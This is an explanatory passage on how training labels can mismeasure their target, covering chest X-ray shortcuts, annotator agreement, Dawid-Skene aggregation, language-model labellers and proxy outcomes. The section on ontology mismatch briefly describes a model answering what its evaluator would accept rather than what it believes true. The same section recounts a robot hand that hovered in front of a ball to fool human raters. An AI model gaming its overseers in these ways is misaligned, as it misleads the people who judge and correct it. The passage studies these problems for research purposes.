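It is less certain how common drains are in ChestX-ray14, even though a drain is a plain physical object. Olesen and colleagues used annotations of 3,543 pneumothorax images from the collection, which marked drains in 49.5% of the men's images and 42.8% of the women's, far below Oakden-Rayner's 80%. The two groups labelled different samples, and some of the later annotators were not radiologists.

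When labels are more detailed, fewer rules fit them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* uses a second collection, SIIM-ACR, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel. A rule that locates the chest drain will not reproduce these outlines. This approach only works when labellers can point to the target. They cannot outline a lie this way, and detectors trained on labelled lies can learn surface features of the text instead.

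### What the list of categories decides

Labellers can only choose from the categories they are given, so whoever writes the list of categories decides part of what the target means before anyone looks at an image. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. The team then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader types and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time.

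The second model may be no better at distinguishing Martian terrains. If a model's predictions stay the same, merging categories can only raise its accuracy, because confusing two terrains no longer counts as an error once they share a label. The accuracy of random guessing rises from 1 in 14 to 1 in 5. If merging the first model's answers had alone raised its accuracy to 92%, 18 of its 26 percentage points of error would have been mix-ups within the new groups. But the team trained a new model, so the true split is unknown. The purpose was to choose landing sites for rovers. If a merged category includes both terrain that would trap a rover and terrain that would not, the higher-scoring model is worse for that purpose.

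The field guide behind the mushroom dataset had a third category for unknown edibility, but the dataset has only "edible" and "poisonous", with the unknown mushrooms labelled "poisonous". That is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, because the label then means "don't eat it". It would mislead a toxicologist who wants to know which features go with poison, since some of the unknown mushrooms may be harmless. The dataset doesn't record which ones were unknown, so nobody can separate them from the poisonous ones by looking at the labels.

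ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each of its 1,000 categories, then asked crowd workers only whether each picture matched the category searched for. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes this from classifying a picture, which means choosing among all the labels that might apply. The two tasks can give different answers, because a label can look plausible until one sees a better alternative. For example, workers accepted a picture of a feather boa as a "quill" and a picture of a school bus as a "passenger car".

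Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked workers the broader question. They used six image models to suggest labels for the 50,000 validation pictures, an average of 7.4 per picture. They kept the original label where all the models agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 pictures, five workers judged up to eight candidate labels at a time and could accept several. A statistical method then weighted the workers by their estimated error rates. This left 3,163 pictures with no acceptable label. About 29% of the relabelled pictures either showed several objects or belonged to one of ImageNet's near-duplicate categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook".

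This made it possible to check which concept the models had learned. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but two of the leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the biases of the labelling process and were partly predicting which search had returned the picture.

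Some of that may be reasonable, since people who photograph a computer tend to put it in the middle of the frame, and a person asked for a single label would probably also say "computer" more often than "desk". But any consistent success at choosing between "sunglass" and "sunglasses" has to come from quirks of the collection. The overall scores also support Beyer and colleagues. Among the weaker half of their models, each point gained on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. By 2020 the best single model gave an acceptable answer for 90.55% of the relabelled pictures, while the original labels were acceptable for 90.02%.

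### Conclusions without the work behind them

The lists in these cases were too short or badly divided. Lebovitz and colleagues found that labels in medicine lose meaning in a different way, because they record what an expert concluded but not how the expert got there. They spent eleven months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, sat in on 31 meetings and followed the evaluation of five AI tools by managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

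All five tools had good published results. The breast X-ray tool had an AUC of 0.93, 0.11 above that of the radiologists it was compared with, and the tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray had an AUC of 0.989. All five disappointed in the hospital's own trials. When the managers viewed the brain-tumour tool's outlines on a screen, they saw that it had marked half the scalp.

The managers began to compare how the tools and the experts worked. A radiologist who reads a breast X-ray also looks at the patient's earlier images, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. The experts in the developers' study had seen only the current image, so that human and machine would have the same information. One manager called this "not even close to real practice". The ultrasound tool based its answer on two cropped images, without clinical facts about the patient that its users considered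 very important. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between know-what, the conclusion that a label can record, and know-how, the practices experts use to deal with uncertainty.

The paper is not entirely clear about what the experts without earlier images did for the breast X-ray tool. It lists biopsies as the tool's ground truth, so these experts may have supplied the human comparison rather than the training labels. In that case the labels were good but the comparison was unfair, because the tool beat radiologists who lacked evidence they would normally use.

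The trials are also limited as evidence against the tools, because the hospital mostly scored the tools against the opinions of one or two of its own experts, and experts follow different standards. Bone-age specialists, for example, use different atlases of reference images, so a tool's estimate can differ from a specialist's because the tool learned a different atlas. The managers came to doubt their own labels for this reason. They still went ahead with three of the five tools, including the brain-tumour one, because they thought almost anything would improve on their existing way of measuring tumours.

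Know-how seems to include both skill in looking and knowing how to gather evidence. Skill in looking might mean recognising a suspicious texture that nobody can describe. A model doesn't need a record of that skill, because it can learn its own mapping from images to diagnoses if the diagnoses are right. Experts also gather evidence by pulling up the earlier image, checking the history or ordering a biopsy. A model that receives only the current image can't make up for the lack of that evidence, however many labels it has.

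### When the model has no matching concept

In the cases so far, the model could in principle have learned the right concept, but the labels also fitted another one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a theoretical report on how to find out what an AI system knows, considers a worse possibility called ontology mismatch, in which nothing in the model's internal categories corresponds to the labeller's concept. An ontology here is the set of categories that someone uses to describe the world.

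"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the running example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, whose owners want to know whether the diamond is still there. If the system predicts events by tracking atoms and has no category for objects, somebody has to translate "the diamond is still there" into a statement about atoms. Labelled examples could teach such a translation for ordinary days and ordinary thefts, but many translations would agree on all of those examples and could still disagree if, say, a thief slowly replaced the stone one atom at a time. The labels therefore don't determine the right translation, even when the system's predictions are perfect. Even a model that has the concept of a diamond may have learned to give the answer its evaluator would judge correct instead of the one it takes to be true.

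Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out mathematically what human feedback leaves open. In their setting a person rates what an AI system did. They assume that the person cares about certain features of the behaviour and adds them up, so that the true value of a course of events ξ is

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) · R_ω

where λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly feature ω is really present, R_ω is how much the person values that feature, and the sum runs over all features. The person doesn't see ξ, only an observation o, such as a video. The rating therefore depends on ε_ω(o), which is how strongly the person *believes* the feature to be present:

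rating(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) · R_ω

Lang and Forré take an example from a well-known experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball on video, so people rated it highly. A system that treats this rating as correct learns to hover in front of the ball. If the developers know that the person believed the ball was in the hand, they can still learn from the mistaken rating by counting it as a rating of grasping.

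Even with the beliefs known, the values R may not be. Suppose a robot washes up, and the person might care about clean plates, dry plates or both. In every video the person believes the plates to be both clean and dry, or neither, and gives 10 points or none. All one can infer is

R_clean + R_dry = 10

The values could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5, so nobody can tell what the person would think of clean, wet plates. A rating of one video that the person believes shows clean, wet plates would resolve the ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believed were present when giving a rating. A video of wet plates that look dry doesn't help, however many times the person rates it, because the person believes the plates are dry.

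The result assumes that someone knows the person's features and beliefs, but Lang and Forré say that nobody can write these down. They prove that a substitute description is enough if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and can represent everything the true one could. The second condition holds when a linear translation maps the substitute's features to the person's and preserves what the person believes about each observation. They tentatively propose taking the substitute from the internal features of a large, general-purpose model, but have not tested this. It would work only if such models contain something close enough to human concepts.

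### Evidence that models share human concepts

There is a reasonable case that labeller and model mean the same thing by the target, because large models learn from text and photographs that people produced. Their training data also includes many more situations in which one of two similar concepts applies and the other doesn't. One hospital's X-rays may never show a chest drain without a collapsed lung, but a model trained on medical textbooks has sentences in its training data that explain the difference.

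Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that different networks are coming to represent data in the same way and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence comes from comparing image models with language models. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the test, two models count as aligned if they place the same items close together. For example, if an image model puts photographs of a cat and a tiger close together, and a language model puts their captions close together, that counts towards alignment. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as the models got larger.

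Later work casts doubt on this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears with only one measure, the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the results in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggest that some of the apparent convergence is spurious correlation, which can arise more easily in larger models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share a structure of meanings but denies that this structure is reality itself. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper objects that a distribution is not the kind of thing a representation can converge to.

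The most relevant objection for labels is the disjunction problem, an old problem from philosophy that *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies to the hypothesis. If an internal signal in a chest X-ray model becomes active for collapsed lungs and also for drains, it could represent "collapsed lung" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "collapsed lung or drain" and always be right. Measuring what the signal varies with can't settle which one it represents. Agreement between models can't settle it either, because two models that learned the same shortcut will agree very closely.

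Chest X-ray models that learn from doctors' language offer a more direct test. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models built to match images with text. For each X-ray, they compared how well the model matched it to "Chest Pneumothorax" and to "Chest No Findings", with no further training on labels. Five of the six models did better on images with drains than on images without them. The sixth did not, but its AUC for pneumothorax on another collection was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Learning from human descriptions therefore does not reliably stop models from using drains as a shortcut, at least in models of this size.

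How much it reduces the shortcut is hard to tell. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of one of the six models and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. But they also sorted the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain. Within the drain group, a drain therefore no longer separates patients with pneumothorax from those without, so a model that relied on it would gain little there. Both teams also needed drain labels for X-rays without pneumothorax, and produced them with a detector trained only on X-rays with pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the X-rays without pneumothorax and found that the detector had missed a drain in three. It also labelled 46% of the test images without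 pneumothorax as having drains, which seems very high next to the 15% to 23% in CheXpert.

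## When labellers disagree

Those drain labels came from a detector, but people also disagree about drains, and about most other things that datasets record. A hospital can measure this disagreement by having two people label the same scans independently. The result is easy to misread, because the two can agree by chance or make the same mistake.

### Measuring agreement

Two readers who rarely say "positive" will agree on most scans even if they label at random. Suppose each reader marks 10% of the scans positive and they agree on 90%. If both chose their positives at random, they would both say "positive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the scans and "negative" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

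Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low figure reflects real disagreement about which scans are positive. Each reader marks 10% of the scans positive, but both mark the same scan positive only 5% of the time, so when one reader marks a scan positive, the other agrees half the time.

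Many projects calculate kappa on a sample and, once it is high enough, have one person label each remaining example. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that a high kappa is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

A high kappa isn't necessary for accurate labels, because kappa depends on how common each answer is. Take two labellers who are each right 90% of the time on both positive and negative examples and who make their mistakes independently. If half the examples are positive, their kappa is 0.64. If 95% are positive, it drops to 0.25, although the labellers are just as accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter's example of this effect gives a kappa slightly below zero, but they used the labellers' accuracy in the formula instead of their rate of agreement. The corrected figure still supports their argument.

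High agreement isn't sufficient either, because kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement. Two labellers who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question have a kappa of 1. In a milder case, annotators marking names in a collection of text tended to miss the same hard names. Kappa also doesn't show which of two readers is better or which answer to record for a particular scan.

### Majority vote

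The simplest rule is to record the label that most labellers chose. With three independent labellers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the examples and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five such labellers.

These gains come entirely from the labellers erring independently. If all three make the same mistakes, their majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one labeller alone. Most real cases probably fall between full independence and identical mistakes. Suppose every labeller gets the same 10% of scans wrong, like the pneumonias behind the heart, and they err independently on the rest. Each labeller could still be right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of three would be right only about 87% of the time, and adding more labellers could not raise that above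 90%.

A majority vote also gives every labeller the same weight. Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the hospital would do better to ignore the two weaker labellers. But it would have to know which ones they are, and it has no correct answers to check them against.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors take the same patient's history and write down different things.

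The method describes each labeller j by a table, the confusion matrix. Its entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that labeller j records answer l when the true answer is k. For a yes/no question, the table comes down to how often the labeller says "yes" to a true yes and how often to a true no. The method also needs πₖ, the share of examples whose true answer is k. It then works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the truth. For each example, this is usually the share of labellers who gave each answer.
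2. Treat the guess as correct and fill in the tables by counting. An example that is 70% likely to be a "yes" counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no. Update the shares πₖ in the same way.
3. Treat the tables as correct and work out the truth again. By Bayes' rule, the probability that example i belongs to category k is proportional to πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), where yᵢⱼ is the answer that labeller j gave.
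4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". No round can make the recorded labels less probable under the model.

The third step can overrule a majority. Suppose half of all scans are positive, and the labeller with an accuracy of 0.9 says "yes" while the two with an accuracy of 0.6 say "no". If the truth is yes, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.144 / 0.180, or 80%. The result also depends on the shares πₖ. If only 10% of the scans were positive, the same answers would make "yes" just 31% likely.

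The algorithm doesn't know these accuracies at the start. In a simplified version with unlimited data, a single accuracy for each labeller and half of the scans positive, it can begin by treating the majority answer as the truth. It then estimates the strong labeller's accuracy at 82% and overestimates that of the weak ones at 76%. When the strong labeller disagrees with the others, the algorithm gives the strong labeller's answer a 31% probability of being correct in the first round. This probability passes 50% only in the sixth round and eventually settles at 80%.

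It seems odd that anyone can learn accuracies from labels alone, but in this simplified version one can do it by hand. The strong labeller agrees with each weak one on 58% of the scans, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. Write aⱼ for the accuracy of labeller j and Aⱼₘ for the rate at which labellers j and m agree. If their mistakes are independent, then

2Aⱼₘ − 1 = (2aⱼ − 1)(2aₘ − 1)

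Three labellers give three such equations in three unknowns. Solving them for the strong labeller gives (2a₁ − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64, so a₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. Both solutions fit because replacing every labeller's accuracy a with 1 − a leaves the agreement rates unchanged. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes this as a general problem, since the model treats the category names as interchangeable. Starting from the majority vote normally resolves the ambiguity, because it assumes that labellers are mostly right.

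The full tables can also make biased labellers useful. In an example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two labellers choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, yet the probability of category 1 is only 11%. Category 1 is rare, and the two labellers who chose it often say "1" when the truth is 2, while the third rarely misses a true 1. A labeller who says "yes" 90% of the time, regardless of the truth, has no effect on the result.

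The improvement over voting can be modest. In an example from *Aggregating MA*, a set of tutorial slides, labellers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm labelled 743 items correctly, about 93%, which was three percentage points better than a majority vote.

### Mistakes that labellers share

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out two assumptions behind the method. The first is that each labeller behaves the same way throughout, which rules out a radiologist who gets worse towards the end of a night shift. The second is that labellers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. If a patient has pneumonia and one reader misses it, the next reader is no more likely to miss it.

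The estimates depend mostly on the second assumption, and a small change to the example shows what happens without it. Suppose the two weak labellers are still right 60% of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because one copies the other. They now agree on 100% of the scans, and each still agrees with the strong labeller on 58%. The same equations give the weak labellers an accuracy of 100% and the strong labeller an accuracy of 58%, because they treat the weak labellers' shared answers as correct and measure the strong labeller against them.

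Copying is only the simplest way for this to happen. Hard examples can have a similar effect, because a scan that misleads one reader tends to mislead others. One extension, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each example. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the probability that labeller m is right about example i is

1 / (1 + exp(−αₘβᵢ))

where αₘ is the labeller's ability and βᵢ is larger for easier examples. As β falls to zero, everyone's chance of being right falls to one half. That describes a blurred scan on which people guess, but not a clear-looking scan on which they all confidently give the same wrong answer. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add further properties of the example, including how easy it is to guess, and they describe the output as "consensus categories", which seems the right name for it. These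 richer models have a cost. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that later researchers proved when the simpler model's parameters can be recovered from the labels, but that for models with difficulty and ability this is unclear.

No refinement of this kind can expose an error that every labeller makes. If all the labellers call a scan negative, the algorithm receives the same answers whether the lung is healthy or pneumonia is hidden behind the heart. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a laboratory result or some scans with known answers. Doctors have the same difficulty when they evaluate a medical test without a perfect test to compare it with.

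### Rules as labellers

Labellers can also be programs. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to labelling functions, which are short programs that each label the examples they recognise and abstain on the rest. To find sentences claiming that a gene causes a disease, one function might look the pair up in an existing database, while another checks for a particular pattern of words. The database lookup would label fewer sentences than the pattern check, but more accurately.

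Ratner and colleagues give each function a probability of labelling an example at all and a probability of being right when it does. They estimate both from the functions' overlaps and conflicts, with no hand-labelled data. When the functions err independently, their model is equivalent to the basic model for crowd workers. They then train a second model on the resulting label probabilities instead of on hard labels. They tested the approach on extracting relations from text, using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. It averaged 2.34 points higher than a baseline that took its labels from existing databases.

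Programs often share errors for obvious reasons. Two programs that search X-ray reports for "pneumonia" and "pneumonic" will both mislabel a report saying that neither was found. Ratner and colleagues therefore let the user declare that two programs are similar, or that one exists to fix the other's mistakes, and the method estimates how strong the link is. Programs have an advantage over crowds here, because whoever wrote them can read them and see what they have in common.

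The mathematical guarantee also needs the strong condition that, once the functions' labels are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the right answer. This condition fails for a scan that every function labels wrongly but whose pixels clearly show the infection.

### Language models as labellers

Many researchers now ask a language model for the label, and they also use models as judges to score other models' output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper's suggestion that ChatGPT may already be better than crowd workers at this, and argues that the enthusiasm is premature.

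Chehbouni and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between reliability and validity in measurement theory. A labeller is reliable if it gives the same answer when asked again. A label is valid to the degree that it measures the target it is said to measure. A model that always gives the longer summary the higher score is perfectly reliable, but its scores are not valid measures of accuracy. Chehbouni and colleagues find that researchers have mostly examined reliability.

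The usual evidence for validity is that a model's scores correlate with human scores. That evidence is only as good as the human scores, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations in which researchers often defined their criteria differently or not at all. They also examine SummEval, a widely used benchmark of summaries, whose human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Of three papers that tested language models against those scores, one used the original definition of fluency but mixed in irrelevant material, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The papers also used other scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. A correlation shows that the model's scores tend to rise and fall with the human ones, but it is not clear what either set measures.

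*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* also reports that language models often apply a criterion differently from how the instructions define it, and that they mix up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Correlations with human scores can look artificially high when the humans were unsure. This is a position paper that reviews other people's experiments, so it can't show how often these faults spoil a result. Its criticism of human scores could also favour the models, since a model that disagrees with bad human labels may be the better labeller.

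Some researchers use the Dawid-Skene algorithm to combine labels from several models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends it when the models have different patterns of error. It is hard to tell whether they do, and the chest X-ray models with the drain shortcut and the coding models that reproduced parts of the same benchmark give some reason for doubt. Models trained on much the same text and images can easily learn the same mistakes, and they then resemble the two copying labellers.

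*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify programmers' comments about AI and combined their answers with the algorithm, "assuming independence". Two labellers have only one rate of agreement but at least two unknown accuracies, so their labels alone can't determine the result, even if the assumption holds. The researchers supplied 400 human labels as a starting point, and the result presumably depends heavily on them.

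A better use for 400 human labels might be to test the assumption that the models err independently. If two models are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4% of the examples, or 16 out of 400. If their errors coincide completely, both will be wrong on 80. If both are wrong on 50, the second model adds much less information than the algorithm assumes. Measuring how often the models agree can't replace this test, because two accurate models would also agree often.

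The algorithm can still reveal mistakes that a model makes inconsistently. *BayesPath* (2026) had a model name the organ in slides of human tissue, voting once for each of several views of a slide. A modified version of the algorithm used only these votes to identify the model's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle and spleen for oesophagus, and a comparison with the true organs confirmed them. This presumably worked because the model voted correctly on other views of the same slides. If it had called every view of every heart "muscle", its votes would not have revealed the mistake.

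### One right answer, several or none

We have assumed so far that there is a right answer and that some labellers missed it. This is hard to dispute for pneumonia. When one radiologist points out a shadow that another overlooked, the other will often change their answer, which makes sense only if it was wrong. The assumption is also a reason to train labellers, check their work and pay for better evidence. Without it, a careless label would be just another point of view. How strongly people feel about their answers proves little about whether a right one exists, since two radiologists can both be certain and still disagree about a lung that is either infected or not.

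A second group of researchers thinks that many examples have several legitimate answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) associates this view with *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) and *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). Human label variation means disagreement that comes from different but defensible readings.

The best argument for keeping labellers' disagreements in the data is that some persist when the labellers see the same item again. Chew and colleagues imagine two people deciding, on two occasions, whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no both times. Neither has made a mistake, and a closer look at the sentence wouldn't change either answer, because they differ on what counts as offensive. A majority vote would keep only one of their judgements. Sometimes the language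 itself allows two readings, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", although most people will favour one of them.

But stable disagreement can have other causes. A reader who never learned what pneumonia looks like behind the heart will give the same wrong answer every time and stand by it. Stability rules out carelessness but doesn't show that both answers are legitimate.

In *Undefinable True Target Learning* (2025), Yang notes that some researchers already say a true target *may* not exist, and goes further by saying that it does not. Yang words this more carefully in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (2026), saying that the true target does not objectively exist "as a universally accessible object". If so, no source has a privileged answer, and Yang proposes that experts and non-experts build the labels together, an approach Yang calls Democratic Supervision.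 Each example gets several "inaccurate true targets", each of which partly describes it.

Starting this way is reasonable when nobody yet knows what the target is. Yang came to the idea through medical images where the thing to be labelled was inherently ambiguous. If a tumour shades gradually into healthy tissue, there may be no fact about which pixel is its edge, and treating one expert's outline as the truth hides this. Yang also says that people who don't know what the target is can adopt the assumption as a way of working, even where a target physically exists. On that reading, the assumption is fairly sensible advice about method.

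It is much weaker as a claim about what exists. A target can be "not universally accessible" because it doesn't exist or because nobody can observe it, and an infection that no available test can confirm is still in the lung. The formal definition also relies on the underlying target it is supposed to do without, because it requires the facts in each inaccurate target to be a subset of the complete facts about the underlying one. Yang says this underlying target is only a formal reference, but without it nothing makes the labels inaccurate. The definition also doesn't allow for false labels. If one reader says the lung is infected and another says it isn't, their answers can't both be part of one consistent set of facts.

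The demonstrations have the same problem. In an artificial test environment, Yang counts it as a success that the system ends up close to an underlying explanatory structure, which means that such a structure exists. The real application is finding bicycle lanes in street pictures. The researchers treat themselves as people who don't know what a bicycle lane is, although the city that painted the lanes presumably knows.

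### A test for which view fits

For a given dataset, one might hope to settle the matter by looking at the pattern of disagreement. Chew and colleagues propose a way to do this. They begin with the traditional view, in which the label that person i gives to example j on occasion t is the true value μⱼ plus an error, and they split the error into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of the example, which affects everybody; ρᵢ is a lasting tendency of the person, such as strictness or lack of training; and σᵢⱼₜ is the noise of the occasion, such as tiredness. A fourth component, δᵢⱼ, allows for several legitimate answers by giving each person a personal truth, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. If δ matters, some people should consistently understand one another's answers better than other people's.

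They tried this on VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled. For each pair, the annotators said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each of the labels and reasons made sense, including their own, without being told whose they were.

Chew and colleagues first treated the label that the most annotators approved as the truth. By this standard, their model implies an error rate of about 6% on ordinary pairs and 35% on ambiguous ones. But they called a pair ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the difference follows almost directly from the definition. Sentence length and overlap in wording were almost no help in predicting errors.

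Next, they counted an error only when people rejected their own earlier label and reason. The differences between examples then nearly vanished, while the differences between annotators became large. People were also somewhat less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous pairs. This result fits the idea that people who disagree about such pairs each have a reading that makes sense to them.

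Chew and colleagues' test uses all 7,710 judgements of whether a label and its reason made sense. It estimates how much the chance of approval varies with four factors.

| What approval varies with | Variance | What a high value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The pair of sentences | 0.94 | Some examples are hard for everybody |
| Who judged the label | 1.16 | Some people are stricter than others |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 | Some people's labels are better received by all |
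| The combination of the two people | 0.23 | Some people share a way of reading |

According to their rule, one shared truth fits best when the first variance is much larger than the others. Individual truths fit best when the variances for the person who gave the label and for the combination of people are much larger than the first. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to individual truths.

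Their figures don't satisfy that rule. The variances for the labeller and for the combination add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the variance for the sentences. The only value above 0.94 is for the judge, and it comes from just four people, so one unusually strict annotator could account for much of it. Strictness is also different from having another reading, since approving more labels doesn't mean finding more truths. Even the 0.23 may overstate how far people share a way of reading, because four of the sixteen combinations are people judging their own labels, and most people find their own reasons convincing.

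The evidence for all four components is also weaker than the paper suggests. Nobody labelled the same pair twice. The two "occasions" in the analysis are two ways of scoring one label, with and without regard to the written reason, so the variation between them is weak evidence about tiredness or distraction. The data do show that some pairs were hard for everyone and some annotators were much stricter than others. Chew and colleagues allow for such a mixture, and they acknowledge that even a strong pairing effect could come from shared habits or unequal expertise instead of several truths. The design seems worth repeating with forty annotators instead of four.

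### Training on the spread of answers

If several answers are legitimate, a project can keep all of them. For example, when seven out of ten labellers call a comment toxic, the project can record 0.7 instead of "toxic". A model trained on these labels with the log loss learns to predict the share of labellers who would call a comment toxic.

When labellers disagree, recording only the majority's answer trains a model to overestimate the share of people who hold the majority view. Imagine a large group of similar comments, each of which would offend 60% of people. A model trained on the share of people each comment offends learns to output 0.60. So does a model trained on the answer of one randomly chosen person per comment, although it needs more comments. If the project asks five people about each comment and keeps only the majority's answer, 68% of the comments are labelled "toxic" and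 the model learns to output 0.68. With hundreds of people per comment, it would learn to output something close to 1, even though 40% of people would not be offended.

For pneumonia, the vote shares would be the wrong training target. Suppose seven out of ten readers say "pneumonia" and three say "no pneumonia", each reader is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half of all such patients are ill. The odds that this patient is ill are then 4⁷ to 4³, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%. If the readers share some of their mistakes, the probability is lower, but there is no reason to expect it to match the 70% vote share. The right training label for the same vote therefore depends on whether the three dissenters made a mistake or have a different opinion.

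For testing when there is no single truth, Chew and colleagues recommend comparing the model with the whole distribution of answers or with the answers of particular groups. This requires several answers for each test example, because one recorded answer isn't enough to tell whether a model that outputs 0.6 for a comment is right or wrong.

Someone usually has to turn the distribution into a decision eventually. A moderator either removes a comment or leaves it up. The model's output of 0.6 doesn't determine which, so the site needs a threshold. Choosing one means deciding what share of people a comment may drive out of a discussion before the moderator removes it. A majority vote also sets a threshold, at one half, usually without anyone having discussed it.

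The share also leaves out who gave which answer. Suppose 40% of people find each of a thousand jokes offensive, and the site leaves up anything that offends fewer than half. If a random 40% are offended each time, everyone sees about 400 jokes that offend them. If the same people are offended each time, all thousand jokes offend them and none offend anyone else. The recorded share is 0.4 for every joke in both cases, so a model trained on the shares can't distinguish them. A project that keeps each person's answers can find out which case it is in and could train a model to predict how different groups would respond, though the site would still have to decide which jokes to leave up.

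## Stand-in outcomes and outcomes that were never observed

People who rate comments or read X-rays are at least trying to judge the target itself. Many other labels come from records kept for a different purpose. A court wants to know which defendants will commit another crime, but its files contain only arrests. An employer wants to predict who will be good at a job, but has data on past salaries. In both cases the record is only a proxy label for the target.

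An accurately recorded proxy can still mislead. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that uses past salary to measure an employee's quality. The tool will give lower ratings to any group that employers have underpaid. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that nobody was arrested for.

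Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two districts reoffend, and that the police arrest half of the reoffenders in the northern district and a quarter in the southern one. A label based on arrests is positive for 10% of people in the north and 5% in the south. A model trained on these labels with address as an input will rate northerners as twice as risky, although the two districts have the same rate of reoffending. The label error is systematic relative to the target, so more arrest records from the same police will not correct it.

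### Five sources of bias

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, drew a causal diagram of how recorded outcomes come about. A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. This diagram contains the target Y\*, the label Y and three other variables:

- X is the information that the model receives, such as a defendant's criminal record.
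- Z is information that the human decision-maker has and the model lacks, such as what a social worker hears on the telephone.
- D is the decision, for example to release the defendant or to treat the patient.

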